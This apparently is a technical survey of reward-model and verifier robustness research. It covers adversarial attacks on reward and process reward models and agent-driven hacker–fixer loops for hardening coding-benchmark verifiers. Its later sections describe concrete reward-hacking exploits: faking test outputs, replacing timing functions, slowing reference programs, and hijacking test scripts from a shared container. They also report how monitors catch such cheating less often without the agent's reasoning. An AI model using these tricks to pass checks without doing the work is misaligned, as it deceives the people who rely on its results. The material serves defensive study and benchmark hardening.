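Adv-RM cannot detect a failure when both reward models overrate the response. Suppose a poor answer scores 2.0 from the target and 1.8 from the second model, with λ = 10 as before. Its attack reward is 2.0 − 18.0 = −16.0, lower than the −7.0 that the good answer earned, so training steers the adversarial policy away from this failure.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such responses. The problem is probably common, because two reward models that differ only in the order of their training data will learn many of the same accidental patterns. Even models from different developers can share a bias. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models preferred confident wrong answers to hesitant ones. A bias of that kind could remain after any number of Adv-RM rounds, and an ordinary policy could still exploit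 it.

Bukharin and colleagues also tested whether attacks on one reward model work on another. They found weak transfer for the Skywork model and none between the Nemotron models. This is limited evidence that reward models rarely share errors, because part of the result follows from the method. To attack the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model, they used the 70-billion-parameter one as the second model and rewarded the adversarial policy for writing responses that the smaller model scored poorly, which made those attacks very unlikely to transfer to it.

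A search doesn't need a second model if its responses are certain to be bad. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) ensured this in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* by scrambling the attacker's output. Their attacking language model writes a response, and a fixed mapping replaces each token with another, so the reward model always receives gibberish. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the attacker using only the reward model's score.

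The target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. Reference answers written by GPT-5 scored 17.5 on average. With one mapping, the gibberish averaged 33.6 and outscored the reference answer 97.6% of the time. With the other, it averaged 43.8 and all 800 test responses outscored their references. Random tokens averaged −3.4 and never outscored the reference, so the high scores depended on particular patterns the attacker found, not just on the text being unfamiliar.

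Zhang and colleagues' result shows that a leading reward model can have severe errors in a region that Adv-RM is unlikely to reach, because Adv-RM searches only among responses a language model would naturally write. They didn't test a reward model that Adv-RM had retrained, so the result doesn't show that the repair fails. An ordinary policy is also unlikely to reach that region, because nobody scrambles its output. The shared errors that matter more for training are in readable answers that seem good but aren't, and finding those still requires a better judge.

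### Resistance to a different attack

Adv-RM stopped succeeding after two rounds, but by then the reward model had trained on the output of two earlier versions of the same attack. As with the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, an attack adapted to the repair might still succeed. A new search could start from a different language model, use a different second reward model, or run for longer.

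In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) observe that Bukharin and colleagues never tested their retrained models against standard attacks. Tamber and colleagues experiment on reward models and two kinds of search-engine model, which also score texts, and conclude that adversarial training against one kind of attack often fails to protect against others.

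One of Tamber and colleagues' tests edits a rejected response until it outscores the preferred one. The edits include misspellings, word swaps and token replacements chosen with gradients. The search scores 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 candidates in all. They needed a budget this large because smaller ones made reward models look more robust than they were.

They also trained models against several kinds of attack at once. For each response, the training procedure makes a damaged copy, for example by inserting an unrelated sentence, and penalises the model if the copy scores higher than the original. This needs neither a second reward model nor a gold reward, since random damage shouldn't improve a response. The combined training made models more robust than any single method did, sometimes even against the attack that method was designed for. It also reduced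 reward hacking in RLHF. But it works only for changes known in advance to be harmful, so it can't teach a reward model that, say, a confident tone is sometimes unjustified.

The policy experiments by Bukharin and colleagues are better evidence of hardening than the failure of their attack. An ordinary policy is trained to score highly on the target without regard to any second model, so it tests the target differently from the attack that found the failures in the training data. But it tests only the weaknesses that one training algorithm finds in one run.

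### REFORM: using the reward model to guide the writing

Adv-RM finds only responses that the target reward model overrates. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) introduced REFORM, which also looks for good responses that the reward model underrates. REFORM doesn't need a second reward model or an adversarial policy trained with reinforcement learning.

REFORM intervenes while a language model is writing. To produce an underrated good response, it starts with a policy trained on the human preferences, which should tend to write good responses. At each step, it takes the five tokens that the policy considers most likely to come next, and chooses the one with the lowest value of

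r(x, response so far plus the new token) − α · log π(new token)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the policy's probability for the token, and α controls how much fluency matters. In an invented example with α = 1, one token would give the partial response a score of 0.4 but has a probability of only 0.1, so its value is 0.4 + 2.30 = 2.70. Another would give a score of 0.6 and has a probability of 0.5, so its value is 0.6 + 0.69 = 1.29. REFORM chooses the second token because its value is lower. The first token's score is only 0.2 lower, too little to justify making the text less natural.

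To produce an overrated bad response, REFORM does the reverse. It uses a policy trained on the same preferences with the labels swapped, which should tend to write bad responses, and chooses tokens that raise the score. In both cases the policy replaces the gold reward. The method assumes that a good policy still writes good text when every token choice is biased towards a low score, which Pathmanathan and Huang checked using Google's Gemini as a judge. They also found that choosing from ten or more tokens at each step uncovered more overrated bad responses but made the text less readable.

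The cause of a discovered failure can be unclear, as one published example shows. A user asks for help with a cyberattack. A refusal with erratic capital letters and misspellings scores −1.2, while a harmful answer scores 2.1. The capitals may have lowered the refusal's score. But the response marked as preferred in the dataset is also harmful and scores 3.3, so the reward model could instead have learned from a bad label.

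To repair the reward model, Pathmanathan and Huang generate variants of only 5% of the training pairs. They choose the pairs with the lowest loss, which the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, because they found in earlier work that such pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. They keep the variants that reverse the model's ranking, add them to the original data with the correct labels, and retrain from scratch.

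Retraining from scratch was important for preserving the reward model's accuracy on ordinary test pairs. On a safety dataset called BeaverTails, the original model ranked 68.8% of pairs correctly, and the retrained one 67.0%. On Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data, accuracy went from 63.3% to 62.7%. With 512 test pairs, these drops amount to about nine pairs and three pairs, which could be chance. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead continued training the original model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy on BeaverTails fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

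The robustness test used four fixed edits: adding unnecessary length, capitalising harmful words, repeating them and misspelling them. Pathmanathan and Huang measured how much each edit lowered the reward model's accuracy, and report an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45%. The retrained models did slightly worse when harmful words were capitalised. Several of the failures REFORM discovered involved the same kinds of edit, so the result is little evidence about other weaknesses.

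Policies trained with the retrained reward model were about as good as before, or slightly better, across best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation. But the reinforcement learning runs were deliberately stopped early, so unlike the Adv-RM experiments, they can't show whether a policy could train for longer. Pathmanathan and Huang expect many of these failures to have little effect on training. They argue that a policy won't learn odd spelling or capitals from a reward model if the starting model doesn't write that way, and suggest that robustness matters more when a reward model ranks text from other sources.

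### ARES: failures of the policy and the reward model together

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, concentrate on failures that the policy already produces. Their method deals only with safety, meaning whether a model refuses harmful requests. An attacking model called the Safety Mentor writes a request by combining a harmful topic, a persona, a goal and a persuasive tactic, such as presenting the request as a teaching exercise. It also writes a harmful answer and a safe one. ARES then tests the policy on the request and the reward model on the answers, and the outcome determines the repair:

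| Policy's own response | Reward model | What ARES repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Gives the Safety Mentor's harmful answer a high score | Reward model |
| Harmful | Gives the policy's response a low score | Policy |
| Harmful | Gives the policy's response a high score | Both |

When the policy writes something harmful, further training can correct it if the reward model gives the output a low score, but reinforces the harmful behaviour if the score is high. This makes joint failures, where the policy and the reward model both fail, the most urgent, and the policy can certainly produce them.

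After 500 rounds of random combinations, each success raises the probability that ARES will choose the same ingredients again. The increase depends on the reward model's score and on how harmful an LLM judge rates the policy's response, on a scale of 0 to 5. For example, a rating of 5 and a reward model score of 20 raise the ingredient's weight by 30%, of which 10 percentage points come from the reward model's score. ARES therefore returns most often to requests on which both the policy and the reward model fail. The adaptive search produced a policy that responded safely to 95% of the requests in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, compared with 88% when the combinations were purely random.

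Liang and colleagues repair the reward model before the policy, since a policy trained on the faulty scores would relearn the same mistakes. They add ordinary preference data to preserve general ability, and examples of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Without those examples, the policy wrongly refused 19% of harmless requests in the XSTest benchmark, compared with 10% when trained on the full mixture.

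ARES tested its method on a small policy with 1.7 billion parameters and a reward model with 4 billion. The comparison models went through the same two repairs, but with 10,800 pairs from a general safety dataset instead of the 4,000 failures ARES had found.

| Test | Before safety training | General safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, safe responses | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| StrongReject, safe responses | 79% | 94% | 97% |
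| XSTest, harmless requests refused | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 48% | 61% | 56% |

ARES did better than the comparison group on safety with less than half as much safety data, but worse on general knowledge. The whole process took 13 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

These figures describe the policy, so they don't show how much repairing the reward model contributed, but another experiment gives an indication. When Liang and colleagues repaired only the policy, using 3,000 failures and the original reward model, it responded safely to 86% of HarmBench requests. When they repaired both, it reached 91% with only 2,000 failures. The reward model's own accuracy on a set of adversarial requests in RewardBench rose from 78.7% to 94.8% after the repair, while its accuracy on harmless requests that it should favour answering fell from 95.2% to 93.4%.

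Finally, Liang and colleagues ran the search again on the repaired system. The share of attempts that exposed a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%, which they take as evidence that the repair was comprehensive. This evidence is open to the same objection as Adv-RM's two rounds, because the system had trained on the failures that this search had found. The figure also combines all three kinds of failure, so a policy that had learned to refuse almost every request of this type would lower it sharply even if the reward model still had serious errors. ARES is also not designed to defend against optimised suffixes like those in Claudini, which Liang and colleagues list as outside its scope.

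## Process reward models under increasing pressure

A reward model that withstands one kind of attack may fail under another, so it helps to try several on the same model. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) did this with process reward models, which grade each step of a solution. It made fixed edits to existing solutions, used gradients to search for added text that raises the score, and trained a policy on the score alone.

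| Test | Attacker's access | Target of optimisation | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed edits | Scores only | None | Change in score after each edit |
| Gradient-based search | Weights and gradients | Up to 100 added tokens | Score of flawed solutions, old and new |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores only | The policy | Score and share of correct answers |

The graders were Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and two versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They score each step of a solution from 0 to 1, and the Qwen grader gives the whole solution the score of its lowest-scoring step.

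### Why the experiment uses mathematics

The second and third tests use problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students with 30 problems a year. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can check it. This gives a gold reward that costs almost nothing and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Open-ended writing has no such check, so experimenters depend on people or on a stronger model that can make mistakes.

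A correct answer doesn't guarantee a good solution, however. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that combined process rewards with a check on the answer. The policy began to write long, repetitive responses that still passed the check, and the run collapsed within five training steps. This problem hardly affects the AIME experiment, because the policies there almost never reached a correct answer.

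### Fixed edits

A 2025 forerunner, also called *Reward Under Attack*, introduced the test set for the fixed edits, PRM-BiasBench. It applies eight kinds of edit to problems and solutions from ProcessBench, a public benchmark. Four kinds change only the wording, and GPT-4o checked that the mathematics stayed the same. The other four break the reasoning or its connection to the question. These are the average changes in score:

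| Edit | Qwen grader | Skywork grader |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase a step | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Use more words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Use fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Substitute a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

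Rewording changed the average score by less than 0.1, as it should. The graders detected some of the other edits better than others. The Skywork grader's scores barely changed in response to unfounded assumptions. Both graders penalised a solution to a different problem less than one that used the wrong numbers, which is hard to justify. The result for removing the question is more ambiguous because the reasoning is still correct.

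Errors like these can change which solution a system selects. In an example from *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025), a process reward model gave a score of 0.973 to a step that required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5, and the system followed that reasoning to a wrong answer.

The graders' indifference to wording may not extend to the number and order of steps. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, inserted redundant steps that restated or verified earlier ones. This raised the Qwen grader's score by more than a tenth on 47.6% of solutions. Rearranging the steps did the same on 30.2% of solutions for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork grader. If a grader averages its step scores, adding m steps to a solution of k steps changes the total by

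m / (k + m) · (average score of the added steps − average score of the original steps)

Suppose a solution's four steps average 0.6 and someone adds two restatements that each score 0.9. The solution's score rises by 2/6 × 0.3 = 0.1, to 0.7, though the reasoning is no better. Shihab and colleagues' percentages count relative increases, so a rise from 0.20 to 0.23 qualifies. The average change could therefore be small, but a policy could still learn to pad its solutions for a small, reliable gain.

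### Gradient-based search

Every kind of fixed edit in PRM-BiasBench lowered the average score, so the edits did not show that a short addition could raise a flawed solution's score close to the maximum. The gradient-based search looked for such additions directly, optimising a sequence of 1, 50 or 100 tokens to add to eight flawed solutions to 2024 AIME problems. The tokens went at the end for the Skywork graders and between the question and the solution for the Qwen grader.

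The search adjusted a blend of tokens at each position, like the continuous relaxations in Claudini's library, whereas GCG swaps whole tokens. It ran for 1,000 steps, with a growing penalty that pushed each blend towards a single token. The researchers then added the finished sequence to eight flawed solutions from 2025 that the search had not used.

| Grader | 2024 solutions, before and after 100 tokens | 2025 solutions, before and after 100 tokens |
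|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion | 0.237 → 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.287 → 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.658 → 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

The attack quadrupled the score from the smallest grader and worked almost as well on new solutions. This is a severe failure, because the same meaningless addition gives many wrong solutions nearly perfect scores. But the paper's general claim that gradient-based attacks inflate rewards on invalid reasoning depends mostly on this one grader. The larger Skywork model's scores rose by about 0.06, and the Qwen grader's scores fell.

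The researchers suggest that the Qwen grader resisted because it uses the lowest step score, so that raising one step's score pushes others down. That may be part of the reason, but the search also seems to have been weak. Against the Qwen grader, it ended with a lower score than it started with, even on the solutions it was optimising. Against the larger Skywork grader, 100 tokens did slightly worse than 50, although they allow far more combinations. A better search might have succeeded. The gibberish attack by Zhang and colleagues on a different Skywork reward model needed no gradients, though it ran without the usual KL penalty.

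### What a wide peak means

We can picture a reward model's scores as a landscape where similar inputs are close together and height is the score. An attack finds a peak. On a narrow peak, a small change to the input loses the high score, while on a wide one, many similar inputs also score highly.

The researchers estimated the peak's width by measuring the volume under the reward surface around the tokens they had found. With 100 tokens, the volume for the smallest Skywork grader was 1.49, compared with 0.69 around random tokens. A wide peak helps an attacker because the search is more likely to find it and the attack can survive small changes to the text.

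A policy in training is more likely to learn to exploit a wide reward peak than a single odd input, because there are many related responses it could find by chance.

But the policy has to get near the peak first, and gradient-based searches often end up far from anything a language model would write. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) compared two ways of finding short token sequences that fool LLM judges. Sequences drawn from a model's own predictions had perplexities between about 1 and 100, while those found with GCG had perplexities of a million to a hundred million. A perplexity of a million means the model gave each token, on average, a probability of about one in a million. A sequence of three such tokens has a probability of about one in 10^18, so a policy would effectively never sample it, however wide the peak around it.

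A wide area is also weak evidence of vulnerability unless the scores in it are high. The Qwen grader had the largest volume of the three, 1.57, even though the attack had failed to raise its score. The search had apparently found a broad area of mediocre scores, which gives neither an attacker nor a policy much to exploit.

### Reinforcement learning on the score alone

In the third test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, on the 2024 AIME problems. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several responses to each problem and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. One run used the smaller Skywork grader and another the Qwen grader. The policy had no access to the grader's weights and, unlike Bukharin and colleagues' adversarial policy, was not rewarded for fooling the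 grader.

With the Skywork grader, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen grader, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. Only the Qwen run strictly matches the paper's headline result of rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

The low accuracy is less surprising given that AIME is very hard for a model this small. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model specialised in mathematics, solves only 4.17% of the 2024 and 2025 problems before further training and 10.83% after GRPO with checked answers. The better evidence of reward hacking is that the reward rose so far without a comparable gain in accuracy.

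A stronger policy might learn something useful before it starts to exploit the grader. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the scores of their own process reward model, without checking any answers. The policy's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 39.5% to a peak of 49.3%. At step 270, accuracy dropped sharply while the process reward was still rising. This pattern is typical of over-optimisation, but an experiment that starts with a policy near zero accuracy can't show the initial improvement.

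### Two ways to exploit a grader

The policy trained on the Skywork grader wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out how much of its reward came from style, the researchers rephrased its solutions to the 2025 problems while keeping the mathematics the same. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had scored 0.246, so rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 that training had added, or 43%.

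The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning. Rephrasing a solution mostly preserves its length and amount of algebra, which the grader may also overrate.

In the fixed-edit test, rephrasing had lowered the Skywork grader's average score by only 0.02. That test appears to have used the larger Skywork model, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but there is good reason to expect a difference. The earlier solutions came from a benchmark and hadn't been worded to score well with the grader. The policy had learned whatever wording scored best, so almost any change was likely to lower its reward. A grader can therefore seem insensitive to style on ordinary text and still reward a policy for learning a particular style.

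Against the Qwen grader, the policy stopped attempting the problems. It wrote one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, then ended its response. That sentence contains no mistake, so a grader that scores a response by its worst step does not penalise it.

Cheng and colleagues saw a similar collapse, in which policies produced a word of thanks or an empty response. They attribute it to the fact that a typical process reward model scores each step from left to right, without information about whether anything follows. It may therefore give a good score to an announcement that would be a reasonable first step but is worthless as the whole response. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports another exploit, in which policies put their entire solution into one step because a one-step solution earned full marks if that step was approved.

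The collapse into opening phrases also happens outside process reward models. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to compare a policy's answers with the correct ones. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of introductory phrases, which the judge kept accepting. On one benchmark, this judge accepted three such English phrases 67% to 71% of the time, even though it was given the correct answer.

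Zhao and colleagues trained new judges on 160,000 ordinary examples and on 20,000 responses that were cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong. The new judges almost never accepted the ten test phrases and symbols, none of which had appeared among the 20,000 responses. One of the judges also agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. The test used a fixed list, so it is weak evidence of what a new policy would find.

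### Whether the gradient attack predicted the training result

The gradient attack on the smaller Skywork grader correctly indicated that a flawed solution could earn a very high score, but it revealed little about how a policy would do so. The attack found a sequence of tokens to attach to any solution, while the policy learned a style of writing.

The prediction was wrong for the Qwen grader, which resisted the gradient attack best but gave its policy a perfect score within 100 training steps. This is probably because the gradient search could only add tokens to a solution, so the flawed steps remained and kept the minimum step score low, while the policy could leave those steps out. Nobody trained a policy against the larger Skywork grader, so the comparison covers only two graders, but one wrong prediction is enough to show that testing a grader with a gradient attack can't replace training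 a policy against it.

A fixed edit that cuts off a correct solution after its first sentence could have exposed the Qwen grader's weakness. Checking whether the score falls takes very little computation and no gradients or training. None of the eight edits did this, presumably because it seems an odd thing to test until a policy does it. Training runs can therefore supply new fixed edits, which developers can use to check later graders before training on them.

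The researchers conclude that current process reward models detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. This describes the Skywork grader better than the Qwen grader, which heavily penalised altered numbers and unfounded assumptions. The Qwen grader's main failure was giving full credit to responses that contained no errors but made no progress. It would need to penalise that lack of progress, and training it to recognise more kinds of error wouldn't help.

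Using the lowest step score can still be a reasonable choice, even though the empty response exploited it. When Cheng and colleagues added up the step rewards, training collapsed by training step 25, but it lasted until step 270 when they used the minimum. Also supplying checked answers for about a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised average accuracy to 53.3%, higher than with process rewards or checked answers alone. This method doesn't correct the grader's errors, and it requires some problems whose answers a program can check.

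## Hacker–fixer loops for automatic verifiers

The policies in the AIME experiment fooled their graders but not the program that checked their answers, because comparing two whole numbers leaves almost nothing to exploit. Tasks for coding agents need more complicated checks, such as whether a server works or a program runs faster than before. These verifiers usually test only a few signs of success, which an agent may be able to produce without doing the work. In training, the result can look like over-optimisation. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a language model whose verifier reward rose while its answers became less correct.

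A verifier's owner can repair it by editing its code. In two papers from 2026, agents do this work: *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, June 2026) and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026).

### How often agents can cheat a verifier

The June work grew out of *Terminal Wrench*, a dataset of exploits. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) took 1,860 command-line tasks from five public collections and told three frontier models to pass the tasks' verifiers without doing the work. The dataset contains 3,632 successful exploits on 331 tasks. The two later papers report 323 and 409 hackable tasks for the same number of exploits, so the share of hackable tasks is between 16% and 22%.

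In 2,243 of the exploits, the agent wrote something that passed the tests but contained no real logic. In others, it fabricated the expected output or replaced a system tool that the verifier relied on. Many tasks had several unrelated weaknesses. In one task, the agent was supposed to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Some agents installed empty packages with the right names, some started a dummy process that looked like the display server, and some replaced the program that reports the resolutions with one that prints the expected answer. Patching one of these exploits leaves the other two working.

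Careful review beforehand doesn't find every hackable task. Terminal Bench 2.0's makers spent an average of three hours reviewing each task and also had an agent try to cheat, according to *every benchmark is broken*, which describes an audit of the benchmark. Zhong and colleagues still counted 13 of the benchmark's 89 tasks as hackable, and Zeng and colleagues counted 47.

The alternative to repairing a verifier is to catch cheating afterwards. Terminal-Bench's maintainers announced in their *leaderboard integrity update* that an agent would judge every passing run. Bercovich and colleagues tested this kind of monitoring with GPT-5.4 as the judge. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, it caught 82% of exploits when it could read the cheating agent's reasoning, but 44% when it could read only the actions and their results.

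### One round of the loop

The June loop has three agents. A hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task, a fixer patches the verifier, and a solver attempts the task honestly to confirm that the patched verifier still accepts real work.

KernelBench, one of the two benchmarks in the paper, makes a round easy to follow. Each task asks for a GPU program, called a kernel, that gives the same output as a reference program but runs faster. The verifier compares the outputs, times both programs and computes

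speedup = reference time / submission time

Suppose the hacker's submission replaces the clock function that the verifier calls with one that always returns zero. The submission then seems to take no time, and the reported speedup is infinite no matter how slow the kernel is.

The fixer receives a record of the attack and the verifier's code. If it decides that the hacker actually solved the task, it can say so and leave the verifier unchanged. Otherwise, it patches the verifier, for example by making it save its own copy of the clock function before loading any submission. The solver then submits an honest kernel. If the kernel passes, the loop keeps the patch. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and gives the fixer the record of the failure to try again on the same exploit.

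In the next round, the hacker attacks the repaired verifier. The clock is now safe, but speedup is a ratio, so slowing the reference program also raises it. One hacker in the experiments found the reference program in memory and made it do useless work before each timed run, and the verifier reported a speedup of 93,862 times. The loop stops after ten rounds, or earlier if the hacker fails three times in a row within a round.

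Zhong and colleagues added two features to help the hacker and fixer find more weaknesses. The hacker can read the verifier's code, though an agent in training or evaluation normally can't. This helped it find the attack that slows the reference program, which none of 49 attempts without the code found. The fixers share a pool of patches, so a repair to code used by many tasks only has to be written once.

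### KernelBench and Terminal Bench

Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model, played both the hacker and the fixer. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, made the final attacks without access to the verifier's code. In some attacks, the model had to carry out a publicly documented exploit from a description, and in the rest it had to invent its own.

| Attempts that passed | KernelBench, before → after | Terminal Bench, before → after |
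|---|---|---|
| Documented exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
| Own attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% → 0% | 39% → 17% |
| Own attacks, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% → 0% | not reported |
| Honest attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% → 98% | 76% → 65% |

The KernelBench result shows that a weaker model can build defences that hold against stronger models, at least when it has more information than they do. Verifier access and the shared pool both contributed. With neither, 52% of the documented exploits still worked, compared with 6% with only the pool and 2% with only verifier access.

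Zhong and colleagues measured these zero success rates on only one task's verifier, for matrix multiplication, by scoring a fixed set of submissions against each version. Each stronger model contributed 49 attacks of its own, so the true success rate could be as high as about 6% even though none succeeded. They argue that a fixed set is fair because an attacker who can't read the verifier and gets no feedback would submit the same thing whichever version was in place. That holds for a single evaluation, but a policy in training receives a reward after every attempt and can adjust to the repaired verifier over thousands of attempts.

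The results on the two benchmarks differed so much mainly because their tasks share different amounts of code. All the KernelBench tasks in the experiment use the same verifier, so work on any task could improve it for the rest. The pool collected 171 changes from 45 tasks. The final verifier for matrix multiplication combined changes from 13 other tasks and none from its own. On Terminal Bench, each of the 77 tasks has its own tests, so the pool could carry over only the standard code around them.

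The Terminal Bench tests also ran in the same container (an isolated software environment) that the agent had worked in, so an agent could leave something behind to interfere with them. The most successful documented exploit leaves a process running that replaces the test script when it arrives. It worked 87% of the time before hardening and 73% afterwards. A few tasks can't be verified reliably in this set-up. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the result looks the same if the agent only deletes it.

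Patches can make a verifier weaker. When the Terminal Bench hacker couldn't read the verifier's code, the finished patches raised the success rate of the documented exploits from 43% to 51%, counting only passes that a judge confirmed as cheating. The hacker had never tried exploits of that kind, so the fixer had no reason to block them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the patches also gave these exploits more scripts to hijack.

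### What the solver protects against

A fixer can reduce attack success to zero by making a verifier reject almost everything. In an invented example, a task asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the original verifier runs each program on one known list. Twenty cheating programs just print that list in the right order. Of twenty honest programs, ten sort the numbers with a loop and ten call the language's built-in sorting function. The fixer notices that none of the cheating programs contains a loop, and makes the verifier require one.

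| Submissions | Accepted before the patch | Accepted after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 exploits | 20 | 0 |
| 10 honest programs with a loop | 10 | 10 |
| 10 honest programs with the built-in function | 10 | 0 |

The patch cuts attack success from 100% to zero, but it also rejects half the honest solutions, a flaw that testing only with attacks would miss. A policy trained on this verifier would learn to avoid the built-in function, which is usually the better choice. Only a solver that uses the built-in function would expose the problem. If solvers are equally likely to use it or write a loop, one attempt misses the problem half the time, and three independent attempts all miss it one time in eight.

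A better patch would run each program on a new list, which would reject all twenty exploits and accept all the honest programs. It would also last longer, since a hacker could get past the first patch by adding a loop that does nothing. Bercovich and colleagues recorded 312 exploits that inserted useless code to satisfy this kind of check.

A similar problem occurred on KernelBench, where Zhong and colleagues saved computation by using the stored reference solution instead of a solver agent. The task instructions recommend the standard function for loading custom GPU code, but the reference never calls it. The fixer blocked that function along with the exploits. The reference still passed, but the final verifier rejected every honest submission from both stronger models. Zhong and colleagues then showed the fixer an honest solution that had failed and had it relax the checks responsible.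 The relaxed verifier accepted 98% of Gemini's honest submissions and 92% of Claude's, and still blocked every attack. The KernelBench column above describes this relaxed version.

A low attack success rate can be misleading by itself. An earlier version of the same verifier had one mostly because it rejected nearly everything. After five rounds, it accepted 5% of the documented exploits and none of Gemini's own attacks, but it also accepted no honest work. After the fixer relaxed it to accept honest work, 41% of the documented exploits and 61% of Gemini's own attacks succeeded.

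Terminal Bench did have a solver agent, but the share of honest attempts that passed still fell by 11 percentage points. In one task, debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a check that compared the program's gradients with a reference. The check stopped hackers from faking a successful run, but it also rejected honest solutions that changed the quantity the model was minimising. The solver made only one attempt per patch, so a patch could survive if it allowed the solution the solver happened to choose.

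### Moving the verifier out of reach

Better checks can't remove weaknesses that come from where a verifier runs. For *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues built BenchJack, a scanner that earned near-perfect scores on nine of ten agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. They found that patches were easy to get around where the agent and the evaluator shared an environment.

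Zeng and colleagues therefore begin by separating the verifier from the agent. When the agent finishes working in one container, the system copies only the files on an approved list into a fresh container, where the verifier runs. The system makes this list automatically by running the reference solution and recording which files it changes. The first list is deliberately broad, often including the agent's whole working directory, and the fixer can shorten it later.

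The hacker–fixer loop then runs for up to 15 rounds, and the hacker can always read the current verifier and the list. Each patch must pass three checks. A reviewer looks for patches that weaken the tests or change the task, the system replays known honest solutions, and a new solver attempts the task without hints.

One round on an image-classification task shows why replaying old solutions isn't enough. To stop programs from looking up the answer from an image's filename instead of examining the image, the fixer added checks on the image content and cut the list of approved files down to the expected output files. All 11 stored solutions still passed. But the new solver had split its honest program across two files, and the program failed because the shortened list left one of them out, so the loop rejected the patch. On its next attempt, the fixer put the missing file back on the list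 and kept the new checks, and everything passed.

### Results as the budget grows

The main test used 102 Terminal Bench tasks that GPT-5.6-Luna, the model running the loop, could both solve and hack. The figures below are success rates per attempt for Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the three attackers by the end. An attack counted only if another model confirmed that it was cheating.

| State of the verifiers | Honest attempts | Own attacks | Documented exploits | Attacks with the verifier's code |
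|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separated, no repairs | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separation did the most against documented exploits, which nearly all tamper with tools or scripts in a shared container. It barely affected attackers who could read the verifier's code, because they could look for outputs that the code would wrongly accept. Defending against those attacks required repairs, which helped more slowly. Over the last ten rounds, attack success fell by one point for the model's own attacks and two for documented exploits, but by almost ten for attackers who could read the code. Measuring only attacks without the code would have made those rounds look nearly worthless. Even at the end, an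 attacker with the code succeeded at least once in three attempts on 72% of the tasks.

The loop's hacker needed access to the code. When Zeng and colleagues removed that access, attackers who had the code beat the finished verifiers 91.2% of the time, up from 63.1%.

Zeng and colleagues also compared the loop with collecting up to 15 successful attacks on each separated verifier and then repairing it once. Attackers with the code beat the repaired verifiers 83.3% of the time when the repair had to pass the three checks, and 72.5% when it didn't. The full loop did better, but it used about $153 of model time compared with $25 for the single repair, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation. The loop is still inexpensive, at about $1.45 per task.

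Without any of the three checks, honest success fell to 71.2%. Removing only the replayed solutions lowered it to 87.6%, and removing only the new solver left it almost unchanged at 91.5%. The checks probably catch many of the same mistakes, and replay seems to catch more than the image-classification example suggests.

The method also worked on other tasks, though not as well. On 155 tasks from SETA, an automatically generated collection, the success rate of Opus 5's own attacks fell from 90.1% to 35.1%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate when solving the tasks honestly also fell, from 92.5% to 84.5%. On 53 KernelBench tasks, hardening stopped almost every attack made without access to the verifier's code, as it had in June. When Opus 5 had access to the code, its attacks still succeeded 81.1% of the time.

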